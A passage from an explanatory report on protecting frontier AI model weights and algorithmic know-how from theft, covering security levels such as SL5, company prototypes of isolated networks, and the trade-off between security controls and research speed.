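RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, has since been working on a standard for that level, so that developers can prepare before they need it. The critique of OpenAI's framework similarly called for the company to have a plan that would at least keep SL5 possible.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list measures that suggest what the highest levels would involve, although their list is for protecting know-how. The measures include isolated buildings shielded so that equipment does not leak readable signals, staff vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these may be impossible without government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need such protection to start planning the slowest parts now, including buildings, vetting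 programmes and supplier checks.

Anthropic has tried a small part of this by prototyping isolated networks. It did not focus on the physical security to match, so the prototypes are better evidence about productivity than about resistance to a top-level attacker. By October 2026 it had also listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce them. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

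A second prototype checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that an intruder had replaced or altered a model, but it would not stop an intruder from copying the weights.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists other projects the company considered in February, including one that would let even its own researchers use models only through APIs. This would address the returning intruder most directly, because a researcher's stolen session would no longer give access to the weights file. Anthropic did not choose it as one of its first two projects.

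### How much protection is worth buying

People who want stronger protection point to what a thief could do with a future model. Google expects that someone with enough computing power and unrestricted access to a model that automates AI research could soon build far more capable models. Anthropic expects that it may become a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. The slowest defences take years to build, so a company that waits for proof of a state attack before starting on them will be too late.

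Sceptics answer that controls slow research, including safety research. They also argue that a thief would gain only a short lead, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by a few months. The EU's code reflects part of this argument, since it exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download.

A rough calculation shows what the two sides would have to agree on. Suppose stricter controls slow a company's research by 5 per cent, or about 18 days a year, and open-weight models are six months behind. If a theft would erase the company's whole lead, the controls are worthwhile if they reduce the yearly chance of theft by at least 10 percentage points. That reduction is much easier to achieve at a company that a state has already chosen as a target than at one that few people want to rob.

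The calculation omits harm to everyone else, which is the main reason not to leave the decision to the company. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, a six-month delay gives other companies time to repair them. Open models can also be only slightly behind closed ones on average but much further behind in a particular dangerous skill. Strong protection is therefore most justified for models with abilities that no open-weight model has, and less justified once one catches up.

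### Know-how that leaks without the file

Sceptics also argue that a rival can learn how to build a similar model without stealing anything as large as a weight file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied these "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, matching a model's performance two years later takes one eighth of the original computing power.

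The study lists 44 ways to obtain insights, compared with the 38 RAND listed for weights. The experts it consulted thought that even the weakest class of attacker could easily exploit people and careless procedures. An egress limit does not stop someone from describing a method in a conference talk or leaving it visible on a screen. As the main defence, the study recommends dividing knowledge so that fewer people know a whole method, with stricter divisions at each higher level.

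Stolen know-how is most useful to a thief who already has enough computers and skilled staff to train a model, such as a large rival or a state. A criminal group without those resources could do little with the know-how but could run a stolen model almost at once. The argument therefore weakens the case for guarding weights against the richest attackers but hardly affects the case for guarding them against others.

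Securing weights is still worthwhile, even against a state, when know-how leaks. Weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat suitable protection of the weights as a precondition for protecting know-how. They also suggest that a company might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its know-how. That seems sensible, because strict controls on a few files disrupt a company far less than restrictions on what its researchers may say to one another.
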